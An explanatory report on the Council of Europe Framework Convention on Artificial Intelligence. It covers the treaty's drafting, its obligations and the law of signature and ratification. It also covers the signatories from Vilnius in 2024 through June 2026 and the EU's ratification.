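# The signing of the Council of Europe AI Convention: Vilnius, September 2024, and the signatories since

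## What was opened for signature in Vilnius, and what does signing commit a government to?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a Council of Europe treaty under which governments undertake to keep the development and use of AI consistent with the three values named in its full title: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is number 225 in the Council of Europe Treaty Series. The Council of Europe opened it for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania, and nine states and the European Union signed it that day. The organisation describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it binds nobody until enough signatories have ratified it, which means formally accepting its obligations. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence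 and Human Rights*, in a copy of 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU member states belong to both. Since it was founded in 1949, it has worked largely by drawing up treaties, the best known of which is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, adopts the text of each treaty. Its Secretary General acts as depositary, the official who keeps the original and records who has signed and ratified it.

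### Drafting, 2019 to 2024

Work on an AI treaty began in 2019, when an expert committee, the CAHAI, started examining whether one was feasible, according to the Council of Europe. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, pressed for a legally binding instrument that non-member states could also join. The CAHAI finished a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021, and in 2022 its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began to draft and negotiate the treaty.

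All 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states took part in the negotiation. The non-member states were Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the CAI settled its draft in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, dates the adoption to September, confusing it with the opening for signature. The committee's final document (Council of Europe, 2024) carries the May date.

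### What the Convention requires, and what it leaves out

Most of the duties in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards ends such as protecting human rights and democratic processes, transparency, accountability for harm, equality and privacy. The duties on remedies are more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that the system and its use are documented, with enough information for affected people to contest a decision based on it, and that those people can complain to a competent authority. Parties must also have a framework for managing risk that covers monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party must assess for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. It must also have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance.

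The words "or maintain" let a party rely on laws it already has. Administrative or voluntary measures can also be enough, according to the Convention's explanatory report, which Rotenberg reprints with the treaty. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best guide to what the drafters meant. They intended to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. A government with strong data protection and anti-discrimination law might therefore have to change little. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, each party chooses between applying the same provisions and taking "other appropriate measures".

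Three fields fall wholly or partly outside the Convention. Matters of national defence are out of scope, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The Convention still covers dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Research and development is exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

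### From adoption to obligation

A treaty of this kind goes through five steps, and the first four do not bind any government to its substantive rules. The first step is adoption, which fixes the wording. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office explains that the Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty by two thirds of the votes cast, provided that these are also a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit. A government whose minister votes for adoption can still decline to sign.

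Opening a treaty for signature takes a second decision by the same majorities. This one was opened at a ceremony in Vilnius, where the governments that were ready signed the original document. According to the Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009), states may sign at any time after the opening and ratify at any time after signing. A government can therefore leave its signature unratified indefinitely.

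A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority. Anyone else, usually an ambassador or another minister, needs a document called full powers, issued by one of those three. A signature alone binds the state under some treaties, but not under this Convention, which Article 30 makes "subject to ratification, acceptance or approval". These are three names for the same step in different legal systems, and "ratification" here covers them all.

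Ratification has a domestic and an international step. The government completes whatever its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and deposits a signed instrument with the Secretary General. Under international law, the deposit is the state's definitive consent to the treaty. The state becomes a party only once the treaty is also in force for it. Entry into force, the fifth act, depends on how many others have ratified.

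Some of the text applies before that point. Under Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties between states, the clauses on signature, ratification, reservations and entry into force apply from adoption, because otherwise nobody could validly sign. A signatory therefore cannot choose which of the AI Convention's duties to accept. Article 34 of the AI Convention permits only one reservation, for federal states, which may need to adjust their obligations to the powers of their constituent states or provinces.

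### What a signature does by itself

The Treaty Office defines signature as a state's expression of interest in a treaty and of its intention to become a party, and adds that the state "is not bound by the signature". Signing does create one immediate duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

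This requires much less than compliance. Article 18 forbids conduct that would undermine the treaty's basic aim before it can take effect. Article 1 of the Convention gives that aim as keeping AI activities, at every stage of a system's life cycle, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A signatory need not pass a law, set up an oversight body or offer anyone a remedy. It also need not report to the Conference of the Parties, the body that will follow up on the Convention, although the explanatory report encourages parties to invite signatories to share what they are doing.

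It is hard to say what act would defeat an aim that broad. Destroying a painting would plainly defeat the aim of a treaty to return it. But the Convention mostly obliges parties to have suitable measures in place, so a government that weakened its AI rules after signing could reply that it would adopt new ones before ratifying. The explanatory report gives one example of incompatibility with the object and purpose, a party that excludes part of its territory without a valid reason, but that concerns the terms on which a state joins, not its conduct beforehand. The Convention also offers no forum for complaints against a state that has only signed, since its article on disputes covers only disputes between parties. In practice the duty is probably a weak constraint, and a signature's significance is mostly political.

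The Vienna Convention does not cover every signatory either. It governs treaties between states, so it does not apply directly to the EU, though under Article 3 its rules still apply between states that have joined an agreement alongside such a body. Several of the signatory states are not parties to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, in a copy of July 2026, shows that the United States signed in April 1970 but never ratified, and it does not list Israel, Norway or San Marino, which all signed the AI treaty in Vilnius. Iceland joined only in September 2025, a year after signing in Vilnius, and because the Vienna Convention is not retroactive, it probably does not apply to that signature.

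For these governments, the duty must rest on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The United States has accepted that it does. In November 1971, President Nixon sent the Senate the Vienna Convention with a State Department report that described the rule in Article 18 as "widely recognized in customary international law" (U.S. Senate, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1971). In a later statement, quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the department said it considers "many of the provisions" of the convention to be customary law, without singling out Article 18.

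A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 prescribes no form for this, and the best-known example is a three-sentence letter. The United States had signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, Under Secretary of State John Bolton wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, the depositary, that the country did not intend to become a party and "accordingly" had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *International Criminal Court* (2002). The word "accordingly" implies that the signature had created obligations until the letter ended them, which fits the view the department took in 1971.

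Annan's spokesman called the step "unique and unprecedented", according to UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002). The spokesman said that the Secretary-General would circulate the letter to the states concerned, and that the parties to the statute would decide its effect. A signatory of the AI treaty could write a similar letter to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who would have to pass it on under Article 36. Only parties can use denunciation, the formal exit in Article 35. Denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, whereas Article 18 sets no notice period for a signatory that decides not to become a party.

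### Who may join, and when the Convention takes effect

Article 30 opens the Convention to the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate it and the EU, 58 possible signatories in all. Other countries cannot join until the Convention is in force.

The Convention can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, Canada and Japan can count towards the five but not the three, because they are not members. Once both thresholds are met, three months must pass, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the following month.

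If the last required ratification reached Strasbourg on 15 March 2027, the three months would end on 15 June and the Convention would enter into force on 1 July 2027. A deposit on 31 March would lead to the same date, while one on 15 April would move it to 1 August. The same formula applies separately to each signatory that ratifies afterwards, so a state that deposited its instrument on 10 September 2027 would become a party on 1 January 2028.

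From then on, states that took no part in the negotiation can join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as signature and ratification together. Under Article 31 they need an invitation, although the Council of Europe said at the opening that countries from all over the world would be eligible to join. The Committee of Ministers may issue an invitation only after consulting the existing parties and obtaining the consent of all of them, so any party can block a newcomer. The committee must then approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority that includes every party with a seat on it. The 11 non-member states that negotiated the Convention need no invitation, because the Convention itself gives them the right to sign.

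## Who signed on 5 September 2024, and what did their governments say?

The conference in Vilnius was mainly about the war in Ukraine. Lithuania held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers, and its justice minister, Ewelina Dobrowolska, hosted an informal meeting of justice ministers called "Towards Accountability for International Crimes Committed in Ukraine". The ministers discussed national investigations, the assessment of evidence and judgments in the defendant's absence, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Justice's *Ewelina Dobrowolska* (2024). The programme also included a session on a special tribunal for the crime of aggression, according to the Council of Europe's *Justice ministers discuss accountability for crimes committed in Ukraine*. Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General, told the conference that the need for accountability "burns more brightly than ever",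 the Council of Europe (2024) reported.

The AI treaty had its own signing ceremony alongside the conference. The ceremony seems to have come first, since *JusMin Gorghiu* (Lupășteanu, 2024) reports a Romanian justice ministry statement that the conference began with the EU's signature. The setting helps to explain why three of the five people known to have signed were justice ministers, and why the British and American announcements dealt with Ukraine as well as AI. *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (EEAS, 2024), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, reports that representatives of Canada, Japan, Mexico, Uruguay and the Holy See also attended, but they did not sign that day. Lithuania did not sign either, because the EU signed in place of its member states.

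Pejčinović Burić called the Convention "a strong and balanced text" and credited its open drafting process, in remarks the Council of Europe published the same day. She hoped that more signatures and then ratifications would follow, so that the treaty could enter into force as soon as possible. Theodoros Rousopoulos, president of the Parliamentary Assembly, welcomed the opening and spoke of "maintaining always human control over what humans have created", PACE reported.

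Dobrowolska (2024) spoke as if the treaty were already in effect, saying it "solidifies a requirement for human rights impact assessments" and "enforces standards for transparency and accountability". The closest provision to the first claim requires each party to have a framework for managing risks to human rights, but lets the party choose its design. The parties are also responsible for enforcement, through their own courts and oversight bodies. Lithuania has remained attached to the treaty, which its diplomats called the "Vilnius Convention" in a *Statement by the Republic of Lithuania at the Security Council*.

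### The ten signatories

The Council of Europe's announcement lists the ten signatories but not the people who signed for them. The British government named its signer in a press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), and the US State Department (2024) named the US signer in a statement by its spokesperson, Matthew Miller. The EEAS named the EU's signer. National news outlets named the other two, Georgia's in Agenda.ge's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE convention on AI* (2024) and Moldova's in Moldpres' *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

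| Signatory | Signed by | Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andorra | No name found | |
| Georgia | Rati Bregadze | Minister of Justice |
| Iceland | No name found | |
| Moldova | Veronica Mihailov-Moraru | Minister of Justice |
| Norway | No name found | |
| San Marino | No name found | |
| United Kingdom | Shabana Mahmood | Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary |
| Israel | No name found | |
| United States | Richard R. Verma | Deputy Secretary of State for Management and Resources |
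| European Union | Věra Jourová | Vice-President of the European Commission for Values and Transparency |

Digital Policy Alert's *Israel signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, attributes Israel's signature to the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology but does not name the person who signed. The signed original would show who signed in all five cases.

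None of the four people named as signing for states was a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, so each would have needed full powers, a document from their government authorising them to sign. The Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit, authorised the EU's signature on 28 August 2024, according to the European Commission's (2025) proposal for the EU to join the convention.

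That proposal also wrongly lists Montenegro among the Vilnius signatories, and other sources make similar mistakes. GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI* includes the Vatican. Wrobel's *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that 57 countries had signed, but that is the number of states that took part in the negotiation. *Norge har signert juridisk bindende KI-traktat*, from the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, counts the EU countries as signatories, although only the EU itself had signed.

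These errors all make the first day's support look wider than it was. Ten of the 58 possible signatories signed: seven member states, two non-member states and the EU. Ratification by those ten alone would still have been enough to bring the Convention into force.

### The British, American and EU statements

The three largest signatories gave different accounts of the treaty. The British government presented it as a way to control a technology. Mahmood said "we must not let AI shape us – we must shape AI". The government said the Convention would commit parties to "collective action to manage AI products" and ensure that countries managed any technology "within strict parameters". The risks it cited included misinformation and decisions based on biased data.

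This description is loose, since the Convention sets no parameters for any product. A reader of the British release could easily have mistaken the treaty for a product safety law.

The release was more specific about domestic law. Once the UK had ratified the treaty and brought it into effect, "existing laws and measures will be enhanced". The Ministry of Justice's example, as reported by the Law Gazette, was that parts of the Online Safety Act 2023 would better tackle AI that uses biased data and produces unfair outcomes. It is not obvious how, since the Act is mostly about what online platforms must do about illegal and harmful material, and the Convention does not require the UK to amend it. The promise is best read as a statement of ministers' intentions at the time. They said they would work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities on applying the treaty's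 requirements as ratification went ahead. Their plan for a law on the most powerful AI models, announced in the King's Speech that July, did not depend on the treaty.

Nick Emmerson, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Law Gazette that the treaty was "a promising start" but "just the beginning".

The American statement was narrower and closer to the treaty's text. Miller said the Convention defined "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and affirmed "the relevance of existing human rights obligations to AI activities". This matches the treaty, which applies in full only to public authorities and their contractors and creates no new rights. Miller added that the United States had long supported the treaty's principles, including accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. On this account,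 the country was promising very little that it did not already accept. Miller did not mention ratification or the Senate, or call the treaty binding.

Miller did not mention companies either, and they had been among the most contentious subjects of the negotiation. *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reports that many considered companies pivotal in the AI industry. They argued that a first treaty on AI that left companies free of any duty would undermine its own purpose and send the industry the wrong message. Under the compromise, each party chooses its own measures for private actors, but must submit a declaration to the Secretary General explaining how it will address the risks they create. The Council of Europe attributed this flexibility to differences between the world's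 legal systems, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported. The phrase "by governments" is therefore accurate about the treaty's firmest obligations, but it omits the weaker ones concerning companies.

The EU's statements were largely about its own AI Act, which regulates the sale and use of AI systems across the EU and had come into force the month before. The EEAS described the Convention as "fully in line with" the Act and said the EU would implement the treaty through the Act and, where needed, other EU legislation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went further, writing on X that the Act "goes global", as De La Feld reported in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* (2024). At the ceremony, Jourová made the more modest point that AI does not stop at borders and said "We need global rules".

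GZERO Media noted that the treaty and the Act share a definition of AI, and EUbusiness listed several of the Act's concepts that reappear in the treaty, such as a risk-based approach and the possibility of bans. But the EU also described the treaty in the Act's vocabulary. The EEAS referred to documentation for "high-risk AI systems", a category in the Act. The Convention's documentation duty covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. The EEAS also referred to "regulatory sandboxes", where the Convention has controlled environments for testing AI under official supervision.

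The larger difference is that the Act places obligations directly on companies that supply or use AI in the EU, and the Convention does not. By signing the Convention, nine other governments endorsed some of the Act's ideas, but not its rules for companies.

Of the three, only the UK told its public to expect changes to domestic law. The United States pointed to its existing obligations, and the EU to an Act it had already passed. The EU was the most open about procedure. The EEAS explained that the Commission still had to propose a Council decision on joining the Convention, and that the European Parliament would have to consent.

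### The smaller signatories

According to Moldpres, Mihailov-Moraru called the Convention "not only a legal instrument, but also a promise" that AI would serve the public good, and stressed human oversight and responsibility. The agency said the treaty complements the EU's AI Act, which Moldova is to write into national law as it joins the EU. The Act's requirements are likely to matter more for Moldova than the treaty's, because they are more detailed and Moldova will need to adopt them anyway.

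Bregadze said Georgia's justice ministry wanted to bring modern technology into the justice system and write rules to keep its use in line with human rights. Bregadze also announced a new body, which 1TV's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE AI Convention* (2024) calls the AI Centre for Law. No other government announced a new institution in its statement.

Two Israeli officials spoke openly about the diplomatic value of signing. Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, said that the Convention made Israel "a full partner in the creation of international policy" on AI. Deputy Attorney General Gilad Noam said that Israel needed to stay involved in international processes despite the war with Hamas, then almost a year old. He said it wanted "to signal to our allies and friends" that it shared their wish to foster innovation while protecting human rights. Wrobel, who quoted both officials, did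 not report any planned change to Israeli law.

Andorra, Iceland, Norway and San Marino do not appear to have made any public statement about the ceremony. Norway lodged a formal declaration with the Council of Europe, but it concerns how Norway will apply the Convention. Digi.no quoted Mahmood in its story on Norway's signature.

### The "first legally binding" treaty

The Council of Europe, the British government, the EEAS and Bregadze all described the Convention as the first binding international agreement on AI, in slightly different words. But in remarks later that month, the US State Department called it "the world's first multilateral treaty on AI and human rights", without saying it was binding.

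The claim is accurate about the kind of document the ten had signed. Governments had made joint commitments on AI before, but in texts that create no legal obligations. One was a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which every member state had adopted earlier in 2024.

The claim depends on its exact wording. The AI Convention was the first treaty devoted to AI, but it was not the first binding law on AI to apply in several countries. The EU's AI Act had come into force in 27 countries a month earlier, although most of its rules did not yet apply. The AI Convention was also not the first treaty to limit what governments may do with AI. All Council of Europe members, including the seven that signed, are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which already prohibited their public authorities from using AI in ways that violated the right to privacy.

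It was wrong to call the Convention "legally binding" on 5 September 2024, because none of the ten signatories had ratified it. Officials mostly acknowledged this further down in their statements. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, spoke of what the Convention would do "once in force". But the subheading of the same press release described it as a treaty "governing safe use of artificial intelligence", although it was not yet in force. GZERO Media's headline was closer to accurate, with "binding" in quotation marks.

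Some Georgian accounts blurred the distinction. Civil.ge's *Georgia Signed CoE Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights* gave the impression that the treaty would take effect three months after Georgia ratified it, though it also needs four other ratifications. *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Georgian research institute IDFI, correctly stated that the provisions become binding through ratification, but then said that "each signatory is obligated" to set up an independent supervisory mechanism, a duty that only parties have.

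Wrobel pointed out that the treaty provides for no fines or other sanctions against a state that ratifies it and then fails to comply. That state would have to explain itself to the Conference of the Parties, through the reports the Convention requires, and to whatever oversight body it had set up at home.

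## Who has signed since, and who has not?

Eleven more states signed the Convention between November 2024 and June 2026, bringing the total to 21. The dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database, and the running total starts from the ten signatures in Vilnius.

| Date | Signatory | Place and occasion | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | Strasbourg; Foreign Minister Ervin Ibrahimović signed | 11 |
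| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan | Council of Europe office in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | Strasbourg, during a visit by Prime Minister Daniel Risch | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | Strasbourg; Albert Rösti, the communications minister, signed | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | Strasbourg, during the EuroDIG conference; Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister, signed | 16 |
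| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | No details found | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | No details found | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | Strasbourg; Foreign Minister Ararat Mirzoyan signed | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | No details found | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | No details found | 21 |

The Council of Europe (2026) also put the total at 21 when Albania signed, and no later signature is known. The Treaty Office's entries for 5 and 9 November 2026 all concern other treaties (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026).

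Several governments signed during a visit or conference that was taking place anyway. The Council of Europe (2025) reported that Liechtenstein signed "in the margin" of Prime Minister Risch's visit, but did not say whether he signed in person. Ibrahimović signed for Montenegro in front of Alain Berset, who had by then succeeded Pejčinović Burić as Secretary General, according to Berset's *Montenegro signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. As foreign ministers, Ibrahimović and Mirzoyan did not need full powers to sign.

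### Canada and Japan in Paris

Canada and Japan signed on the margins of the AI Action Summit. The Council of Europe's programme, *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), scheduled the ceremony for 13:00 at the organisation's Paris office, half an hour before a workshop that was an official side event of the summit. The workshop aimed partly to encourage African countries to join the Convention, and its panel included ministers from Egypt and Madagascar. No African country can join until the Convention is in force.

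In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Foreign Minister Mélanie Joly said the treaty would reinforce human rights and democratic norms and strengthen "transatlantic and global cooperation on AI". Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year, promised to promote the same principles there. Once Canada and Japan had signed, all four G7 countries outside the EU had done so. The other three, France, Germany and Italy, are EU member states.

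Ginette Petitpas Taylor, who oversaw the federal administration as president of the Treasury Board, tied the Convention to a forthcoming AI strategy for the federal public service. Hers was the most concrete Canadian statement, since the treaty's firmest duties concern public authorities. No minister promised a new law or gave a date for ratification. The government said it had engaged with the provinces and territories and sought views from Indigenous partners, experts and the public. The provinces matter because they run much of the public sector, including hospitals and schools, and Canada could use the treaty's reservation for federal states.

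Japan said less about its motives. The programme listed a statement by Hisashi Matsumoto, the parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, straight after the ceremony. Two months later, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' information sheet *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）* (2025) summarised the treaty and noted that Japan had negotiated as an observer since the talks began in April 2022. It did not explain why Japan had signed or whether Japanese law would change.

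### Switzerland, Ukraine and Armenia

On 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris ceremony, Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, announced that it intended to ratify the Convention and make the necessary amendments to Swiss law. It would also keep working on rules for particular sectors such as healthcare and transport, according to the Swiss government's *AI regulation* (2025). Rösti signed the Convention six weeks later. The February announcement is a better guide to what Switzerland meant by signing than the government's statement on the signing, *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which added only that the country was "reaffirming its commitment" to using AI responsibly and in accordance with fundamental rights.

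Ukraine's digital ministry presented its signature as preparation for putting AI into public services, and said it was important to set clear rules first, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV (2025). In NV's English version, the ministry predicts that AI will soon appear "in our work and our dreams", which is probably a mistranslation of Diia ("action") and Mriia ("dream"), the state's apps for public services and for schools. Bornyakov used almost the same phrase, with capital letters, in dev.ua's *Ukraine signed an international convention on AI to guarantee security* (2025). If the ministry meant the two apps, it was talking about AI in government, where the Convention applies in full.

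Bornyakov also gave a diplomatic reason, saying that Ukraine was "integrating into the European digital space" and so building on Europe's best practices. For companies, the ministry planned to introduce HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. dev.ua described the Convention's application to the private sector as voluntary, which is roughly true for companies but not for the states that become parties. Ukraine lodged a formal declaration on its approach to companies when it signed.

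Both Ukrainian outlets reported that Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, also signed the document. He presumably signed to record the event for the depositary, since the Council of Europe is not a signatory.

Armenia gave a similar reason to Ukraine's. Signing would help it develop its legal framework for AI "through close cooperation with international partners", according to the Armenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights* (2026). The other later signatories do not appear to have published reasons. Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Albania are, like Ukraine, candidates for EU membership, and for them, as for Moldova, the AI Act is likely to matter more than the Convention.

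### Why no EU member state has signed

The Convention is open to all 27 EU member states, but EU law prevents them from joining. Where the EU has exclusive competence, a member state may join an international agreement only if the EU empowers it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the EU's own ratification and concluded that the EU has exclusive competence over the Convention and that "only the Union should become a party". Lithuania, which hosted the signing ceremony, therefore could not sign.

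The legal basis is Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive competence over any agreement whose conclusion "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, an agreement may affect common rules if EU law already covers its subject to a large extent. The AI Act and the Convention both cover public bodies and companies, and both leave out national security, military uses and research. The proposal concludes that the Convention should be an "EU only" agreement and not a "mixed" one, which the EU and its member states would join together. Ministers accepted this and pointed to further overlap with EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and defective products.

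When the Council of the EU authorised the signature in August 2024, 24 member states voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. Portugal attached a statement arguing that competence was shared between the EU and its member states. It said that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and that the Convention does not completely exempt it, because exempt activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. On this view, the treaty partly covers national security, which the AI Act excludes.

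Italy took a similar position in July 2025, in a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Abschluss des schriftlichen Verfahrens* (2025). It added that member states must pass national laws for the AI Act to take full effect. Italy still voted with every other government to ask the European Parliament for its consent.

Portugal identified a gap between the two texts, but it is probably too narrow to defeat the Commission's argument, since the case law requires a large overlap, not a complete one. Italy's additional point is weaker, because member states often pass laws to carry out EU regulations without regaining the power to make treaties on the subject. Ministers dealt with the security problem by stating in the 2026 decision that the Commission should not discuss national security or take any position on it in the Conference of the Parties.

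### The EU's 27 votes

Even governments that doubted the legal argument were ready to let the EU join alone if the EU had enough influence in the Conference of the Parties. The conference will make recommendations on interpreting and applying the Convention, and will consider amendments. The parties must agree its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the Convention entering into force, and the EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. The Commission would cast them all after coordinating a position with the member states.

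The EU's voting power depends heavily on that request. If all 21 signatories became parties and each state had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority by itself. With a single vote, it would hold one of 21. If the Convention entered into force with the minimum of five parties, the EU and four states, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Those shares would matter most if the conference decided by simple majority, but the parties have not yet settled whether it will.

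The EU can argue that its 27 member states would otherwise have joined and voted separately. The other parties could reply that one delegation casting 27 votes would leave them little influence, and under the consensus rule any one of them could refuse.

If the EU does not obtain the 27 votes, the Commission should propose, as a fallback, that the EU empower its member states to join the Convention alongside it. In August 2024, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" in that case. France responded that a proposal to let member states join was essential, and that it would examine "all appropriate steps" if the EU secured neither the votes nor the member states' admission. By June 2025, the Commission had moved to France's position and wrote that it "will propose" letting member states join. Italy repeated France's demand and gave a similar warning the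 following month.

The EU would still have to adopt the Commission's proposal for the fallback to take effect. The fallback is also some way off, because the parties cannot adopt the rules on voting until the Convention is in force. In the meantime, each member state may send one representative to the conference as part of the EU's delegation.

The arrangement also makes entry into force harder. The Convention needs ratifications from three Council of Europe members, and as long as the EU's member states stay out, only the other 19 members can provide them.

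### Who else has not signed

| Group | Could sign | Have signed | Have not signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 4 (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye) |
| Non-member states that negotiated | 11 | 5 | 6 (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico, Peru) |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 37 |

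Excluding the EU member states, 31 governments and organisations are free to sign, and about two thirds have. None of the remaining ten appears to have publicly explained why it has not signed.

Azerbaijan and Monaco have not signed the AI treaty, though both still take part in other Council of Europe treaties. Azerbaijan ratified a convention against trafficking in human organs on 26 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for that month. Monaco signed a convention on the manipulation of sports competitions on 3 November 2026, the Council of Europe reported. Either government may object to the AI treaty, or may not have dealt with it yet. Serbia and Türkiye are the only candidates for EU membership that have not signed.

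Five non-member states attended the Vilnius ceremony without signing. Three of them, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, signed within a year, while Mexico and the Holy See still have not. Uruguay is the only one of the five Latin American states that negotiated the convention to have signed it.

### Why published totals differ

The Council of Europe counts 21 signatures, with the EU's counted as one. The Armenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted differently in January 2026, writing that 17 countries and the EU had signed. It left out Armenia, which signed the same day. Adding Armenia gives the total of 19 that the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

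The widest discrepancy is in an article by Rotenberg, which put the number of signatories in January 2025 at 37, "with the European Commission representing the twenty-seven EU states". The Convention had only 11 signatories then, ten states and the EU. Rotenberg evidently counted the EU as its 27 member states, a method that would give 47 today. This is wrong as a count of signatories, and it could mislead a reader about entry into force, since the EU's ratification counts once and not 27 times. It is a reasonable way to estimate how many countries the Convention could cover, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law.

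The Council of Europe's own publications can mislead too. Before Albania signed, the Council's web page on the Convention listed the EU both as a party and among the signatories, so anyone who added the two lists together would have counted 21 signatures when there were only 20. The Council of Europe (2025) report on the Paris ceremony mentioned the opening in Vilnius and then named all 11 earlier signatories, including Montenegro, without giving separate dates. A reader could easily conclude that Montenegro had signed in Vilnius, a mistake the Commission made four months later.

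## How far have the signatures become binding commitments?

Only one of the Convention's 21 signatories, the EU, had ratified it according to the Dutch Treaty Database's copy of 23 October 2026, and no later ratification is known. The Convention is therefore not in force and does not yet bind even the EU.

### The EU's ratification

The EU ratified the convention just over 20 months after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the member states' governments asked the European Parliament for its consent the following month. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties recommended approval, according to the resolution published by the European Parliament (2026). On 11 March 2026 Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.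 European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described this as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed 18 months earlier, and the vote cleared the way for ratification.

Ministers approved the Convention in Luxembourg on 21 April. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU completed its ratification on 15 May, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

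Parliament's summary of the vote focused on children, especially chatbots and apps aimed at minors, and linked the Convention to "preventing manipulative design, undue influence and unsafe AI interactions involving children". The treaty is much less specific. Under its article on the subject, parties need only take due account of children's needs and vulnerabilities. Any detailed protection in the EU will have to come from EU law, because the Council of the European Union decided that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU legislation.

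Ratification changes little inside the EU for now. Its main legal effect will be that, once the treaty is in force, the EU owes other parties a minimum level of protection. If it later cut its own AI rules below that level, it would breach the treaty unless it had first withdrawn.

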